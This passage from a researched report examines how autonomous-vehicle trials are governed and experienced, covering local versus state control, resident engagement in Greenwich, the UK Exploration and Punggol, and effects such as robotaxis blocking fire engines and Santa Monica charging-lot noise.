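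The traffic authority has a weaker role. Its views may influence conditions on routes, kerbs and congestion, but Wong does not describe any right for it to refuse a trial. Residents have no formal part in the decision, so they depend on councillors to raise their objections within the six weeks.

National agencies are responsible for safety, so the council would not be the right body to hear an objection from a parent worried about a child at a crossing, as in Punggol. The council's veto also comes late, because a company may have tested on the same streets for years with a safety driver before it applies for a permit, and the council could not have refused those tests.

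### Who should decide?

Supporters of state or national control usually argue that cars cross boundaries and their rules should not change every few miles. Waymo's Los Angeles service also covers Beverly Hills, Culver City, Inglewood and Santa Monica. If each city could set its own rules on monitors, hours and fleet size, the company would face five regulators on a half-hour trip. Supporters of local control can reply that parking and loading rules already differ between cities, and that software can follow a digital map of such rules more reliably than a visiting motorist can follow the signs. That reply works for closures, speed limits and kerbs, but not for a rule on who must sit in the car, because nobody can put a monitor in at one boundary and take them out at the next. SB 915's population threshold would have reduced the number of local regulators but not removed this problem.

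A second argument for leaving the decision to a state or national authority is that judging a driving system takes engineers who can examine test evidence, and most councils don't employ any. But San Francisco's officials did not need to understand Cruise's software to know that its cars were blocking fire engines, and they had more direct experience of the problem than the state commission did. Britain's system, in which safety is assessed nationally and the effect on the town is assessed locally, is sensible in principle, but some problems belong to both categories. A car stopped in front of a fire station, for example, obstructs traffic and can also delay a fire engine in an emergency.

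Trials also benefit people who live elsewhere. A system that learns to handle a confusing junction in one city can apply what it learned in others, and the riders who gain most may be a minority whom a local majority outvotes. Jennifer Dunnam, who leads the National Federation of the Blind of Minnesota, told the Minneapolis hearing that a blanket prohibition did not factor in the needs of "all who do not drive". Disabled people disagree about local regulation, however. The San Diego Accessibility Advisory Board, in *Ensuring Equitable and Accessible Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles in San Diego* (2026), urged that city to take a regulatory role so that Waymo's arrival would not worsen existing inequities for disabled and older people.

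Advocates of local control argue that the people exposed to a trial should decide whether to accept it, because any mistakes the cars make while they learn will harm people on the route rather than distant state legislators. The argument is strong, but a city council vote is only a rough measure of residents' consent. Minneapolis passed its ordinance by a single vote, so if one member had voted differently, the same streets would have been exposed to driverless cars with no more agreement from the people living there. Commuters and visitors are also exposed but have no vote in the city. Residents don't vote on the learner drivers or heavy lorries that already use their roads either, although a company that runs a trial deliberately creates a new risk and profits from what it learns.

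Local knowledge is the stronger part of the case for city control. City staff know which school lets out at three, which street floods and which road the fire service uses. A state could require companies to use this information without giving cities a veto. Los Angeles relied on voluntary requests, and its staff could not tell whether the company had followed them. That is a strong reason to require companies to share data, respect closures and keep clear of emergency crews, with penalties that the city can enforce. It is a weaker reason to let a city decide whether the vehicles may operate on its roads at all, because the arguments about boundaries and expertise carry more weight on that question.

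### Safety and jobs are different objections

Campaigns against robotaxis usually raise jobs and safety together. In San Diego, council member Sean Elo-Rivera argued in 2025 that Waymo threatened the livelihoods of taxi and delivery drivers. By the time of the September resolution, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026) set that argument alongside reports of robotaxis impeding emergency crews. The Teamsters praised San Francisco for putting public safety first, though the union also has an interest in protecting drivers' jobs. Alliances between these interests are normal in politics, but they make it harder to tell what would satisfy the objectors.

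If a company showed that its cars hurt fewer people than human drivers do and no longer blocked fire engines, a resident who cared only about danger would have little left to oppose. The same evidence would make a taxi driver's position worse, because safer cars could replace drivers sooner. A simple test of whether a proposed rule is about safety is therefore whether its sponsors would still want it if the cars were safe.

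The Minneapolis ordinance is hard to justify purely as a safety measure. Requiring a trained person with access to the brakes makes sense during a trial, but the requirement had no end date and did not depend on a safety record, and the minimum-wage clause protected monitors rather than pedestrians. A monitor who has had nothing to do for months may also be slow to react when needed. Wonsley argued that the late start date gave the council time to learn more about safety and adjust the rules, which is a fair point. Council member Linea Palmisano, who voted against the measure, said it felt "more like saving a particular job" than a regulation for the whole city.

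The jobs objection is still legitimate. North Star Policy Action, a union-backed think tank, estimates that about 12,000 Minnesotans drive for ride-hailing companies and together earn about $209 million a year. A 2024 state study found that 61% of the drivers are immigrants. The $209 million is current earnings, not a forecast of losses, but a large robotaxi fleet would take some of it. Palmisano thinks that protecting jobs is not a city's business, but Minneapolis already regulates ride-hailing companies, so the council was not intervening in that market for the first time.

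The objections about jobs and safety also apply at different times. Waymo's trial in Minneapolis involved fewer than ten cars, with people at the wheel, and the trial itself took no fares from local drivers. The risk to pedestrians, however large or small, began on the first day. A council that wants to protect drivers can still act when a company applies to carry passengers, if the state has left it the power to do so. To protect pedestrians, it has to act before the test cars arrive, when neither California nor Britain gives it a veto.

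## How are residents involved, and does it change the trial?

Residents who cannot refuse a trial may still read about it, answer a survey, ride in the vehicle or spend several days discussing it. People who ride or attend workshops often become more comfortable with autonomous vehicles. Organisers have much less often changed a trial's route, hours or design in response to residents' comments.

### From notice to a say over the route

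Notice gives residents the least power, because information goes only from the organiser to them. In October 2017 Waymo launched what it called the first public education campaign for fully self-driving cars, in the Phoenix area of Arizona. *The Participatory, Communicative, and Organisational Dimensions of Public-Making* (McDowell-Naylor, 2018), a doctoral thesis in political science, describes the campaign's billboards, radio advertisements and website, and its association with Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the National Safety Council. Residents could join a programme for early riders, but the campaign gave them no way to reply.

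A survey lets residents give their views, but the organiser chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers, as LTA did with its surveys of riders in Punggol. A demonstration ride gives residents first-hand experience, but no more power over the trial. In March 2018, members of the public could book a ride in a driverless pod on the Greenwich Peninsula in London, or ask for one as they passed, and then rate the trip online.

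In a deliberative workshop, people learn about a subject over several sessions, question the evidence and discuss it before giving their views. The British government ran such workshops in three places in 2022. Participants can raise matters that a questionnaire leaves out and explain their reasons to the organiser. But workshops take far more of participants' time than a survey, and their conclusions are still only advisory.

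In joint design, residents help to shape what is being tested. In Greenwich in 2017, volunteers rode in a prototype shuttle and then designed a vehicle of their own, but their designs were for an imagined future rather than for that shuttle.

The strongest form of involvement would give residents a say over the route, or over whether the trial continues. Punggol came closest on the route, which LTA planned with grassroots advisers, but LTA made the decision. Residents could not move a route, cut the hours or end the trial in any of these places. The British code recommends engaging the public and lets the organiser choose how.

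### The Great Self-Driving Exploration

The Department for Transport's *The Great Self-Driving Exploration* (2023) allows a comparison between workshops, rides and living nearby. The department commissioned the research agency Thinks Insight & Strategy, with University College London and the vehicle maker Aurrigo. Between June and October 2022 they ran the same programme in Alnwick in rural Northumberland, then Manchester, then Taunton in Somerset. People in all three had seen little testing before. For four days in each place, Aurrigo ran a six-seat shuttle on public roads and a slower two-seat pod in pedestrian areas, both with safety operators.

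The researchers grouped people by how much contact they had with the vehicles. Those with the most contact attended three workshops over three weeks. Of the 264 people recruited, 241 finished. Most were chosen to reflect English drivers and transport users generally, and the rest came from groups that are often left out of research. In Alnwick these included teenagers and people who avoid digital technology, and in Taunton they included older and disabled people.

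The next group was members of the public who took a ride on one of the two open days. The researchers collected 450 survey responses before rides and 352 afterwards. The people with the least contact lived near the trial but neither rode nor attended a workshop. In each place, interviewers telephoned 250 of them before the trial and 250 after it. Finally, 4,027 people across the UK answered an online survey. The department calls this a control survey, but it provided a baseline of national opinion for comparison and could not show how opinion would have changed over the same weeks without a trial.

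#### What the workshops taught

In the first workshop, participants discussed local transport and watched short videos by experts. In the second, they rode in the shuttle and the pod, some of them wearing headsets that recorded electrical activity in the brain. The recordings showed little stress, and excitement that peaked in the first five minutes and then fell. The third workshop was a role-playing game set in the future, in which participants chose measures to promote or restrict autonomous vehicles. They overwhelmingly chose to promote the vehicles, preferring shared and public transport to private cars.

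A safety researcher's statement in the videos that user error causes 88% of road accidents influenced participants more than anything else. For the rest of the programme, they largely took it for granted that autonomous vehicles could make roads safer. The figure is weaker evidence for this than it sounds, because the Department for Transport describes human error as a "contributory factor" in these collisions, not the sole cause, and a machine that replaces the driver can make mistakes of its own. Another speaker warned that new types of crash might emerge, but participants seem to have remembered the 88% figure better than this warning.

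After the workshops, 68% of participants said they knew "a fair amount" about autonomous vehicles, up from 11%. The share who saw more advantages than disadvantages rose from 33% to 51%. Most of this change came from people who had been undecided, while those who arrived with a view, favourable or not, tended to keep it. Women began less comfortable than men but had caught up by the end. Among the 140 people who replied to a follow-up six months later, comfort had slipped a little but was still higher than before the workshops.

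After the workshops, the share of participants who agreed that new technologies are all about profit rather than better lives rose from 13% to 22%, although that change had faded six months later. The share who wrongly believed that vehicles could already legally drive themselves in limited areas under human oversight rose from 30% before the workshops to 49% afterwards, and was 72% among those who replied six months later. The department suggests that people were thinking of the trial they had just taken part in. If so, the trial had left many of them with a false impression of the law on ordinary roads.

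#### What changed for riders

All the riders rated from 0 to 10 how comfortable they would feel using autonomous vehicles and sharing the road with them. The ratings were averaged across several types of vehicle.

| Group | Vehicle ridden | Comfort using, before and after | Comfort sharing the road, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public riders | Shuttle | 6.57, then 7.45 | 6.38, then 7.36 |
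| Public riders | Pod | 6.72, then 7.63 | 6.46, then 7.36 |
| Workshop participants | Shuttle | 7.02, then 7.54 | 6.73, then 7.23 |
| Workshop participants | Pod | 7.09, then 7.57 | 6.91, then 7.43 |

Public riders moved by nearly a point, and workshop participants by about half a point, having already become more comfortable after the first workshop.

The survey of public riders may have counted people who tried both vehicles twice, since its 450 responses include 253 from before a shuttle ride and 197 from before a pod ride. About a fifth fewer responses came in after the rides, and the researchers compared the before and after averages instead of following each person. If riders who disliked the trip left without filling in the second form, the average would rise even if nobody had changed their mind. That could explain the whole increase for the shuttle only if the 54 missing responses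 would have averaged about 3.3 out of 10. This is possible, but it would mean that those who left were unusually uncomfortable from the start, so at least some of the increase is probably real.

The larger difficulty is that the riders chose to take part. Some came because they wanted to ride and others were passing and decided to try it, and before boarding they were already more comfortable with autonomous vehicles than the workshop participants had been at the start. Their answers show that a ride reassures people who are willing to take one, but not how it would affect a neighbour who would never get in, or whether that neighbour would feel any safer crossing in front of the vehicle.

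#### What changed for the neighbours

Among residents who only lived nearby, the share who thought autonomous vehicles could make local transport worse fell from 27% to 21%. Women accounted for most of the drop. Comfort changed little. Only 225 of the 750 people in the second poll had also answered the first, so the department warns that small differences may come from asking different people. Those who answered both polls were more comfortable than those who answered only the second, perhaps because the first call had made them think about the subject.

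The gap between neighbours and participants is more striking than the change in either group. At the end, 21% of the neighbours expected autonomous vehicles to make local transport worse, compared with 2% of the workshop participants. The survey method may explain part of the gap, since the neighbours answered by telephone and the participants filled in a form. Even so, an organiser who listened only to workshop participants would think almost nobody objected.

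#### What participants asked for

Participants drew up nine priorities for any future service. They ranked safety first, followed by a gradual introduction that left people free to choose a human driver. They wanted the public to hear about any remaining risks, because they expected people to distrust a one-sided account. They ranked community consultation eighth, although they called it critical before deployment, and one suggestion was to put "rural advisors" on each project.

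All of this was advice to the government about services that did not exist yet. The 2026 pilot scheme only encourages applicants to talk to community groups, which is less than the consultation participants wanted.

### GATEway in Greenwich

GATEway (Greenwich Automated Transport Environment) was an £8 million project that ran from 2016 to 2018. TRL led it, and Innovate UK and industry shared the cost. It involved the public earlier and in more ways than most trials, through an online map, workshops, an exhibition and public rides. More than 5,600 people signed up to take part.

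Commonplace, a member of the GATEway project, built online maps where people could pin comments to places. Its *GATEway project Sentiment mapping analysis* reports 746 comments from more than 21,000 visitors. Before the trials, 84% of 576 people were positive about driverless vehicles. Once vehicles were running, 64% of the 149 people who commented on seeing one were positive, as were 76% of the 21 who had ridden in a pod.

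This does not show that seeing the pods put people off, because different people answered at each stage and many of the early comments came from enthusiasts with no connection to Greenwich. About 70% of those who commented on the maps were men. Commonplace treats the percentages as indicative only. The comments are more useful for the specific things people noticed.

Before the trials, residents wrote mainly about convenience, such as easier shopping trips, help for older people who could not climb the hills, and better links to the station. Many also worried about particular junctions and wondered whether a driverless vehicle could manage there. Afterwards they complained that the pods were slow and stopped too readily, and some thought the route was too easy to prove anything. Cyclists were the most critical, partly because of a couple of uncomfortable encounters with a pod. One disliked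 a pod stopping as they rode past and would have preferred it to keep a steady speed. A parent reported that their children had jumped out in front of a pod "because they knew it should stop".

Commonplace advised cities planning later programmes to test vehicles openly in the neighbourhoods where they would run, keep them out of space meant for cyclists and pedestrians, and deliver "quick wins" on convenience to gain public support.

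#### Designing a vehicle from the inside

A team at the Royal College of Art ran the workshops inside the shuttle. *Designing with people inside a driverless vehicle*, by Harrow, Gheerawo and colleagues, describes how small groups rode for half an hour while acting out a journey to work, to the shops or to a party. Participants tried to nap with a pillow and blanket, wrapped a present, and dressed up in ties and wigs. The team wanted them to think about what they would do in a future vehicle, not about the technology. Afterwards they spent an hour describing the ride and designing their ideal vehicle, from the seating to the view.

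Of the 48 people who completed the workshops, 20% rated the experience very good and 55% good. Some complained that the shuttle had broken down, and one said that a person had driven it for at least half of the journey. By the end everyone felt positive about driverless vehicles, but this is less impressive given that eight were technology enthusiasts and six were professionals with an interest in the field.

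The design exercise produced useful ideas, especially from disabled participants, who asked for ramps, handrails and secure spaces for wheelchairs. But the team wanted to learn how design might make people more likely to accept autonomous vehicles, and it asked participants only about the vehicle, not about how to design the trial.

#### Whose purposes did the engagement serve?

McDowell-Naylor spent more than two years studying GATEway, observing meetings and events and conducting 19 interviews. He argues that its engagement was "highly managed" and mainly produced knowledge about the public that could help an existing government strategy for autonomous vehicles. He calls this "public-making". The project collected opinions, described the public to journalists and officials, and used those descriptions to guide its own decisions. On this view, the organisers' methods had already settled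 who counted as the public and what it could talk about, so they were not discovering what an independent public wanted.

The project's documents support much of this. GATEway's official aims included understanding social barriers, inspiring the public to engage with the technology and putting Britain at the forefront of a global market. The partners included vehicle engineers, an insurer, Shell and the telephone company O2. Residents had the borough council and its agency to represent them, but no body of their own. The project could therefore learn how people felt about driverless pods from the comments that Commonplace collected, but there was no obvious way for those comments to lead it to reconsider the trial.

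The charge is that GATEway's engagement was too narrow, not that it was dishonest, so publishing complaints about slow pods does not answer it. An organiser could fairly reply that a research project is entitled to an aim, and that GATEway published plenty of criticism. People can also gain from an exercise that serves someone else's purpose, as the blind and elderly people who tried the shuttle may have done.

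The Department for Transport gave participants much more time in 2022 and asked them about their local transport before mentioning autonomous vehicles. But its objectives included gathering evidence for "behavioural change interventions" that would help people accept the technology, so McDowell-Naylor's criticism applies there too, though less strongly. Participants could say how they wanted autonomous vehicles to arrive, but most of the programme assumed that the vehicles would arrive.

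His proposals include giving people outside the industry a larger role as spokespeople and putting citizens on project boards. A citizen on the board would hear about a route before the organisers settled it, which no survey or workshop in Greenwich allowed.

### Does early engagement raise acceptance by 60 to 80%?

Humnabadkar, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) make a much bolder claim for engagement in *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials*, a technical survey of simulation and testing. They write that projects in Hamburg and London showed that engaging citizens during development increases acceptance by 60 to 80%, compared with only being transparent after deployment. That would be a strong reason to consult early, but to establish it, researchers would need to ask the same question about acceptance in two similar populations, one engaged early and one only given information later.

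The survey cites one source for each city. The Hamburg reference has the title and date of a 2020 web page, but its link leads to *ALIKE*, an August 2025 news article in Urban Transport Magazine. The article reports the arrival of a new 15-seat autonomous minibus that would carry its first passengers in 2026. It contains no acceptance figures and no results from engaging citizens. It also covers a different project from the one the survey names, HEAT, an earlier minibus trial that the city's transport operator, Hochbahn, ran in the HafenCity district from 2019 to 2021.

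Neither source supports the claim. The London reference is the Royal College of Art's account of the shuttle workshops. Harrow and colleagues had no comparison group and did not measure acceptance before and after. The closest figure to the one claimed is the 75% of participants who rated the ride good or very good, which measures satisfaction with one ride, not an increase.

The figure is also hard to interpret. If it means percentage points, a rise of 80 is possible only where at most 20% of people accepted the vehicles to begin with. If it means a relative increase, it is far larger than the effect of a ride in the Exploration, where public riders' comfort rose by about 14%. Three weeks of workshops raised the share of people who saw more advantages than disadvantages by 18 points, a relative increase of just over 50%, but only among people who had agreed to attend. The same survey says,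 without citing a source, that public education raises acceptance by about 70%.

Early engagement may still be worthwhile, and the Exploration is reasonable evidence that it makes participants more favourable. Nobody has shown that it does the same for a whole neighbourhood. Higher acceptance would also be a poor measure of whether residents had been heard, since an organiser can raise acceptance by reassuring people without changing the trial.

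### Do street trials test society?

Marres put this question in the subtitle of her study of the British trials. She complains that the organisers tested only separate interactions, which leads her to contrast co-existence with displacement. Co-existence means that people and vehicles share a street while people's other activities there continue. Displacement means that someone moves people or activities out of the way to make room for the vehicle, for example by closing a path for the test.

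An interaction test might record whether a pod stops for a cyclist, and the Greenwich pods did well on this, if anything stopping too often. A test of co-existence would also record whether cyclists kept using the path, whether parents still let their children play beside it, and who gave way when it was crowded. GATEway had put lane markings and stopping bays on part of the route. One commenter feared that the pods would occupy the cycle path and push cyclists in among the pedestrians, while others thought the pods would work better in their own lane. A separate lane might well make the pods faster and safer, but it would take space from other people.

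A trial can displace pedestrians without closing a path. Participants in the Exploration wanted the public to learn how far to keep from a vehicle so that it would not stop. That advice is sensible, and drivers already expect pedestrians to keep out of the road, but the pod ran where people were walking, so pedestrians would have to adapt to it.

Neither project set out to measure such changes. The surveys asked how comfortable people felt, what they expected of the vehicles and whether they would use them, but not whether they had walked a different way that week. Marres's distinction therefore identifies a gap in what the organisers learned, although it does not prove that displacement took place on any scale. The pods were few and slow, and were gone within days or weeks. A permanent service would be a much better test, but the street might already have been redesigned for it by then.

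The case of the children who jumped in front of the pod suggests another reason to look beyond single encounters. The engineers could count the stop as a success, since the pod braked and nobody was hurt. For the family it was a new game, which the children might go on to try with ordinary cars. Only someone who watched the street for longer and talked to its residents would find out whether they did.

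### Trials that changed, and why

The Exploration changed course at least twice. In Taunton the organisers slowed the pod for safety because many young children were nearby, not because anyone had asked them to. Passengers then complained that they could have walked as fast. The organisers also moved Taunton's first main workshop online because Queen Elizabeth II had died. They had otherwise settled the programme and routes beforehand, and the vehicles were in each town for only four days, so even a good suggestion could hardly have changed the trial while it was running.

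GATEway had the same problem with timing. Passengers could ride the public pods only in March 2018, near the end of the project. People said that the route was of little use and that the trial did not resemble a real service. Commonplace responded by recommending that a future trial run a convenient service for several months. The residents' comments may therefore have improved a later trial elsewhere rather than GATEway itself.

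An organiser has a good reason to resist changes once a trial has begun, because the safety case covers particular streets and conditions. Aurrigo prepared one before each of the Exploration's trials, and its insurer and an independent reviewer checked it. If residents ask for a different route, the company has to assess new junctions, and a hurried change could be more dangerous than the original plan. That is a reason to ask residents about the route months earlier. The safety case is a much weaker reason to refuse to keep the vehicles off the road at school closing time or pause the trial for a week, because both changes reduce what the vehicles have to handle.

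Punggol is the clearest case of a trial that changed in response to feedback. Grab's on-demand rides there came out of riders' answers to LTA's surveys, but most of the respondents did not live in the town.

LTA altered the service because riders wanted more convenience, but the change also affected people who had not asked for it. An on-demand service needs more routes than a fixed one, so Grab had to test new ones, and the near miss with the girl at the crossing happened on one of these. LTA restricted the testing only afterwards.

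## What do trials do to daily life in a neighbourhood?

People who live on a test route are far more likely to encounter an autonomous vehicle stuck at a junction or humming outside their bedroom window than one that hits somebody. A trial of five cars with safety drivers causes little of this disruption, because there are few cars and the drivers can move any that get stuck. Most of the evidence comes from cities where companies run driverless fleets, especially San Francisco, where the cars went from testing to paid service on the same streets.

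### What San Franciscans told the commission

In *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, Nordhoff (2023) analysed 325 public comments on letting Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides. The comments were sent to the California commission between February 2020 and August 2023. Most of the writers seemed to have encountered the cars while walking, cycling or driving other vehicles, and only a few had ridden in one.

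Nordhoff, a transport researcher at Delft University of Technology, read the comments, grouped the complaints into themes, and then listed keywords for each smaller theme. A computer program counted a sentence towards a theme if it contained at least two of that theme's keywords.

| Theme | Number of sentences |
|---|---|
| Safety | Near misses and other conflicts 76; no driver to communicate with 76; unpredictable driving 26; autonomous vehicles as safer 1; illegal driving 0 |
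| Social equity | Vehicles that disabled people cannot easily use 51; no public say in the decision 25 |
| Traffic | Congestion and blocked vehicles 52 |
| Society | Data privacy 42; threat to humanity 0 |
| Energy and pollution | 21 |
| Economy | Lost jobs 19 |
| Travel choices | Harm to public transport, walking and cycling 17 |
| Regulation | Liability 16; lack of transparency 0 |

These numbers are a poor guide to how common each complaint was. The program found no sentences about illegal driving, yet Nordhoff quotes five people who described it, including one who saw a Cruise car run a stop sign. The program found one sentence in favour of the cars' safety, while Nordhoff quotes eight supporters. Nordhoff acknowledges that the two-keyword rule explains some of the low counts. The rule can also overcount complaints. "Pedestrian" and "crosswalk" are both keywords for the lack of a driver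 to communicate with, so a sentence praising a car for stopping at a crosswalk for a pedestrian would count as a complaint. The counts total 422, so more than four-fifths of the sentences matched no theme.

The 25 sentences about having no say include some of the angriest writing in the collection. "We did not consent to this," one person wrote, and several others called themselves guinea pigs or lab rats. They complained partly about danger and partly about who benefits. One writer predicted that if the cars ever became safe, it would be thanks to thousands of San Franciscans who had been put at risk and would receive nothing, while the companies kept the profits. Another asked the commission for more local participation. A resident could object to how the companies and the state made the decision and still accept that the cars drive well.

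The 325 comments cannot show how many San Franciscans agreed, because the writers chose themselves and the city has about 800,000 residents, or roughly 2,500 for every comment. People whom a car had nearly hit, or who felt safer cycling beside a driverless car than beside a human driver, had much more reason to write to a regulator than people who had passed a hundred of the cars without incident. The comments were also public, so later writers could repeat earlier ones, as Nordhoff points out, and nobody recorded the writers' age, income or occupation. The comments are still useful as a list of things that can go wrong on a street, often with a place and a description that somebody could check.

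### Blocked buses and fire engines

One San Franciscan told the commission that a stationary driverless car had blocked the number 44 bus they were riding. The driver let passengers off, including elderly and disabled people, and the car was still there twenty minutes later. Another writer timed a car that stopped behind a fire engine in the middle of a junction and held up northbound traffic for ten minutes before reversing out.

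Three years later, after Cruise had left the streets, Waymo's cars caused similar trouble. On the night of 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after the fireworks left dozens of them stranded in the Presidio, a large park in the north of San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Some ran out of power, and crews had to tow them. One car with passengers inside drove over a lit firework, but nobody was hurt. Mayor Daniel Lurie then contacted the state about the cars' part in the jam (Barmann, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, 2026).

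Human drivers were stuck in the same jam, so the autonomous cars did not cause all of it. But a fleet is more vulnerable than a group of separate drivers, because its cars all run much the same software and many go to the same event at once. When one car cannot cope with a situation, the others nearby probably can't either.

Delays caused by autonomous vehicles matter most when they hold up a fire engine. The San Francisco Fire Department told ABC7 San Francisco that it had collected 31 internal reports of incidents with autonomous vehicles (*SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). An officer writes each report for a deputy chief, who takes it to the companies. Crews drive around a stopped car if there is room. If there isn't, an engine can end up nose to nose with a Waymo that has stopped because it detected the siren. Stopping makes sense on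 a wide road, but on a narrow street a human driver would back up or pull into a driveway. Firefighters can scan a code on the car to report the problem, but a department spokesman said this works only some of the time.

Thirty-one reports over several years is not many for a large fire department. The count includes only incidents that officers thought worth writing up, and it does not measure how much time crews lost. The mayor said he had seen improvement over the previous couple of years. Still, the reports show that such incidents recur, and even one blocked engine can put people in a burning building in greater danger.

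Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, wants the companies to pay a fee whenever a vehicle impedes an emergency response or sets off a false emergency report. She describes it as a way to recover the city's costs. California does not let cities regulate how the cars operate, so a charge for costs may be easier to defend than a fine. In July 2026 the city attorney was drafting the measure.

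The federal government treats the problem as national. In a letter to developers dated 8 July, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) described "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers. It had documented vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. It told the companies that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases", so failing to handle them is a fault in the system.

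The letter carries some weight because NHTSA is also relaxing rules for the industry and praises the technology in the first paragraph. But Carrier Management (2026) noted that NHTSA gave no number of incidents and named no company. It also reported that a Waymo had partly blocked fire trucks on their way to an apartment fire in Dallas in late May. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) interprets the letter as aimed at Waymo, which had driverless operations in 11 American cities by then. Any company with far more driverless cars than its rivals will account for more of the incidents, so even if the letter is aimed at Waymo, that doesn't show that its system handles emergencies worse than another would.

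A safety driver can prevent much of this by taking the wheel and pulling over. The bigger change for neighbours may therefore come when the company removes the driver, which can be years after the first test car arrives.

### Noise at night and cars with nobody in them

In Santa Monica, California, Waymo's robotaxis charge in two lots on Broadway, beside people's homes. Residents began to report problems in October 2024, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Santa Monica residents, citizens group join legal fight against Waymo 'nuisance'*. They said noise and strong lights kept them awake. The city asked Waymo to change its overnight operations and tried mediation before both sides went to court. Waymo maintains that its use of the lots is lawful and says it has spent money on software updates, noise barriers and changes to how the cars behave.

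On 27 July 2026 a Los Angeles County judge ordered Waymo to stop operating its Santa Monica charging lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. until the case goes to trial. The city had sued for public nuisance, a claim against an activity that interferes with a neighbourhood's comfort or health. The City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026) reports that the judge found the city would probably win. The judge also found that the residents' loss of sleep outweighed the burden on Waymo, which could still carry passengers at night in cars it had charged by day. The city is a party to the case, but the Santa Monica Daily Press describes the order in the same way in *Court halts overnight charging operations at Waymo facilities in Santa Monica*.

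The injunction brought less than three weeks of relief. On 14 August the Court of Appeal suspended it while considering Waymo's challenge, before the city had filed its opposition, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction* (2026). The suspension let Waymo return to 24-hour operation but did not settle who was right.

The case shows that a city can keep some power when the state controls the vehicles. Santa Monica could not refuse Waymo's cars, and it says it does not want to. But it could go to court over the land where the cars charge, and write rules for where future charging sites may go. This works only when the nuisance comes from a specific site. ABC7 Los Angeles' *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026) reports that residents of Westchester, a Los Angeles neighbourhood, complained in June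 2026 that Waymos were parking on their blocks at all hours. Those cars were on the public street, where anyone may park, so a court order would be much harder to get.

People on Broadway also live with noise from a service used across the region. A rider ten miles away benefits from the overnight charging without hearing it.

Complaints about empty cars are also common. "Most self-driving cars I see are empty," one San Franciscan wrote to the commission, and others described cars circling their neighbourhood day and night or travelling in packs. Taxis drive empty between fares too, but a test car may drive for months without carrying anyone because the company wants the miles. Several writers blamed the empty cars for exhaust fumes, a weak complaint because Cruise and Waymo were running electric cars in San Francisco. An empty electric car still takes up road space and makes some noise,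 without providing a service to the people it passes.

### Crossing in front of a car with no driver

Pedestrians at a junction often look at the driver to judge whether it is safe to cross. This comes up repeatedly in the San Francisco comments. A senior cyclist wrote that they relied on eye contact and found it frightening to reach an intersection without it. A blind person who worked in the city feared that a car might hit them and their guide dog. Others defended the cars, saying they stop fully at stop signs, keep their distance from bicycles and never get impatient. Both views can be right, because a car may yield more reliably than a human driver and still give the person in front of it no sign that it is about to.

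The British trials did not measure whether they changed how people use a street. Some evidence comes from Sion, a small Swiss city where PostBus, the national bus operator, began running an autonomous shuttle in June 2016. The shuttle carried up to eleven people round a 1.5-kilometre route in the old town, on streets shared with pedestrians, at no more than 20 kilometres an hour. It had no steering wheel or pedals, but an attendant on board could take over with a reconfigured games controller. Eden, Nanchen and colleagues interviewed shopkeepers, residents, pedestrians and drivers along the route for *On the Road with an Autonomous Passenger Shuttle* (2017).

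More than half of the interviewees said they either avoided the shuttle completely or took extreme care when walking or driving near it. Some could not interpret its movements, and some thought the technology might fail. Many suggested larger indicators, sounds or an electronic display on the outside to show what the shuttle was about to do. This is a mild form of displacement in Marres's sense, since people kept away even though nobody had closed a path.

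The evidence for this finding is weak, however, because Eden and colleagues published it while interviews were still going on, did not say how many people they had spoken to, and combined avoidance and extra care in a single figure. The shuttle was also an early, slow one. Their other results suggest that people in Sion were fairly relaxed about it. People thought the shuttle was good for the town's image, and many had ridden it once out of curiosity and never again, because the route covered an area they could easily walk. They also thought it slowed the traffic.

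The team's video recordings show how a person on board can help by signalling to other drivers. In one, the shuttle is turning left by itself near a blind spot when a driver behind tries to overtake. The attendant looks at the driver and holds up a hand. The driver keeps coming, so the attendant gestures more forcefully and speaks aloud, and the driver waits. Once the shuttle has turned, the attendant waves the car on. The software was driving throughout but had no way to tell another driver to stop. The girl in Punggol and the shuttle that turned across her path had a similar problem, as neither could clearly show the other what they were going to do.

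#### The Pittsburgh cyclists

By contrast, larger surveys in Pittsburgh found favourable views of the cars. Uber began testing on the city's streets in September 2016, and Bike Pittsburgh (BikePGH), which campaigns for cyclists and pedestrians, surveyed people about the cars in 2017 and again in January 2019, receiving 1,119 and 795 answers. *AV Survey Results 2019*, which the group published on 5 February 2019, reports that people felt safer sharing the road with autonomous vehicles than with human drivers, slightly more so than two years earlier.

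By 2019, 53% of survey respondents in Pittsburgh had encountered an autonomous vehicle while cycling, up from 35%, and 61% had done so on foot. Most described these encounters with words such as "unremarkable". About 70% approved of Pittsburgh as a place for testing, and 19% disapproved. Seventy-two per cent expected autonomous vehicles to make the streets safer, and 15% expected them to make them less safe. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Thirty-seven per cent said this had lowered their opinion, but their written answers blamed the company more than the technology.

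The respondents also chose to take part. Nearly half were members of Bike Pittsburgh (BikePGH), 94% had a car in the household, and fewer than 5% were under 24. In the first round, 321 answers came from an email to 2,900 donors and the other 798 from the general public, according to BikePGH's *Autonomous Vehicle Survey of Bicyclists and Pedestrians in Pittsburgh*. The question asked respondents to compare autonomous vehicles with human drivers. The group's members had long experience of bad human drivers, so the approval partly reflects how badly they thought people drive.

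*Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bedekar, 2025) reanalyses the answers to Bike Pittsburgh's 2019 survey. Car owners who knew nothing about the technology rated the vehicles' safety at 2.8 out of 5 on average, while those who were extremely familiar with it gave 4.0. Knowledge may reassure people, or enthusiasts may read more about the technology. Bedekar attributes the survey to the city's transport department and dates it to 2021, which must be a mistake, because the groups in that comparison add up to 787 people, almost exactly the number who answered Bike Pittsburgh's survey.

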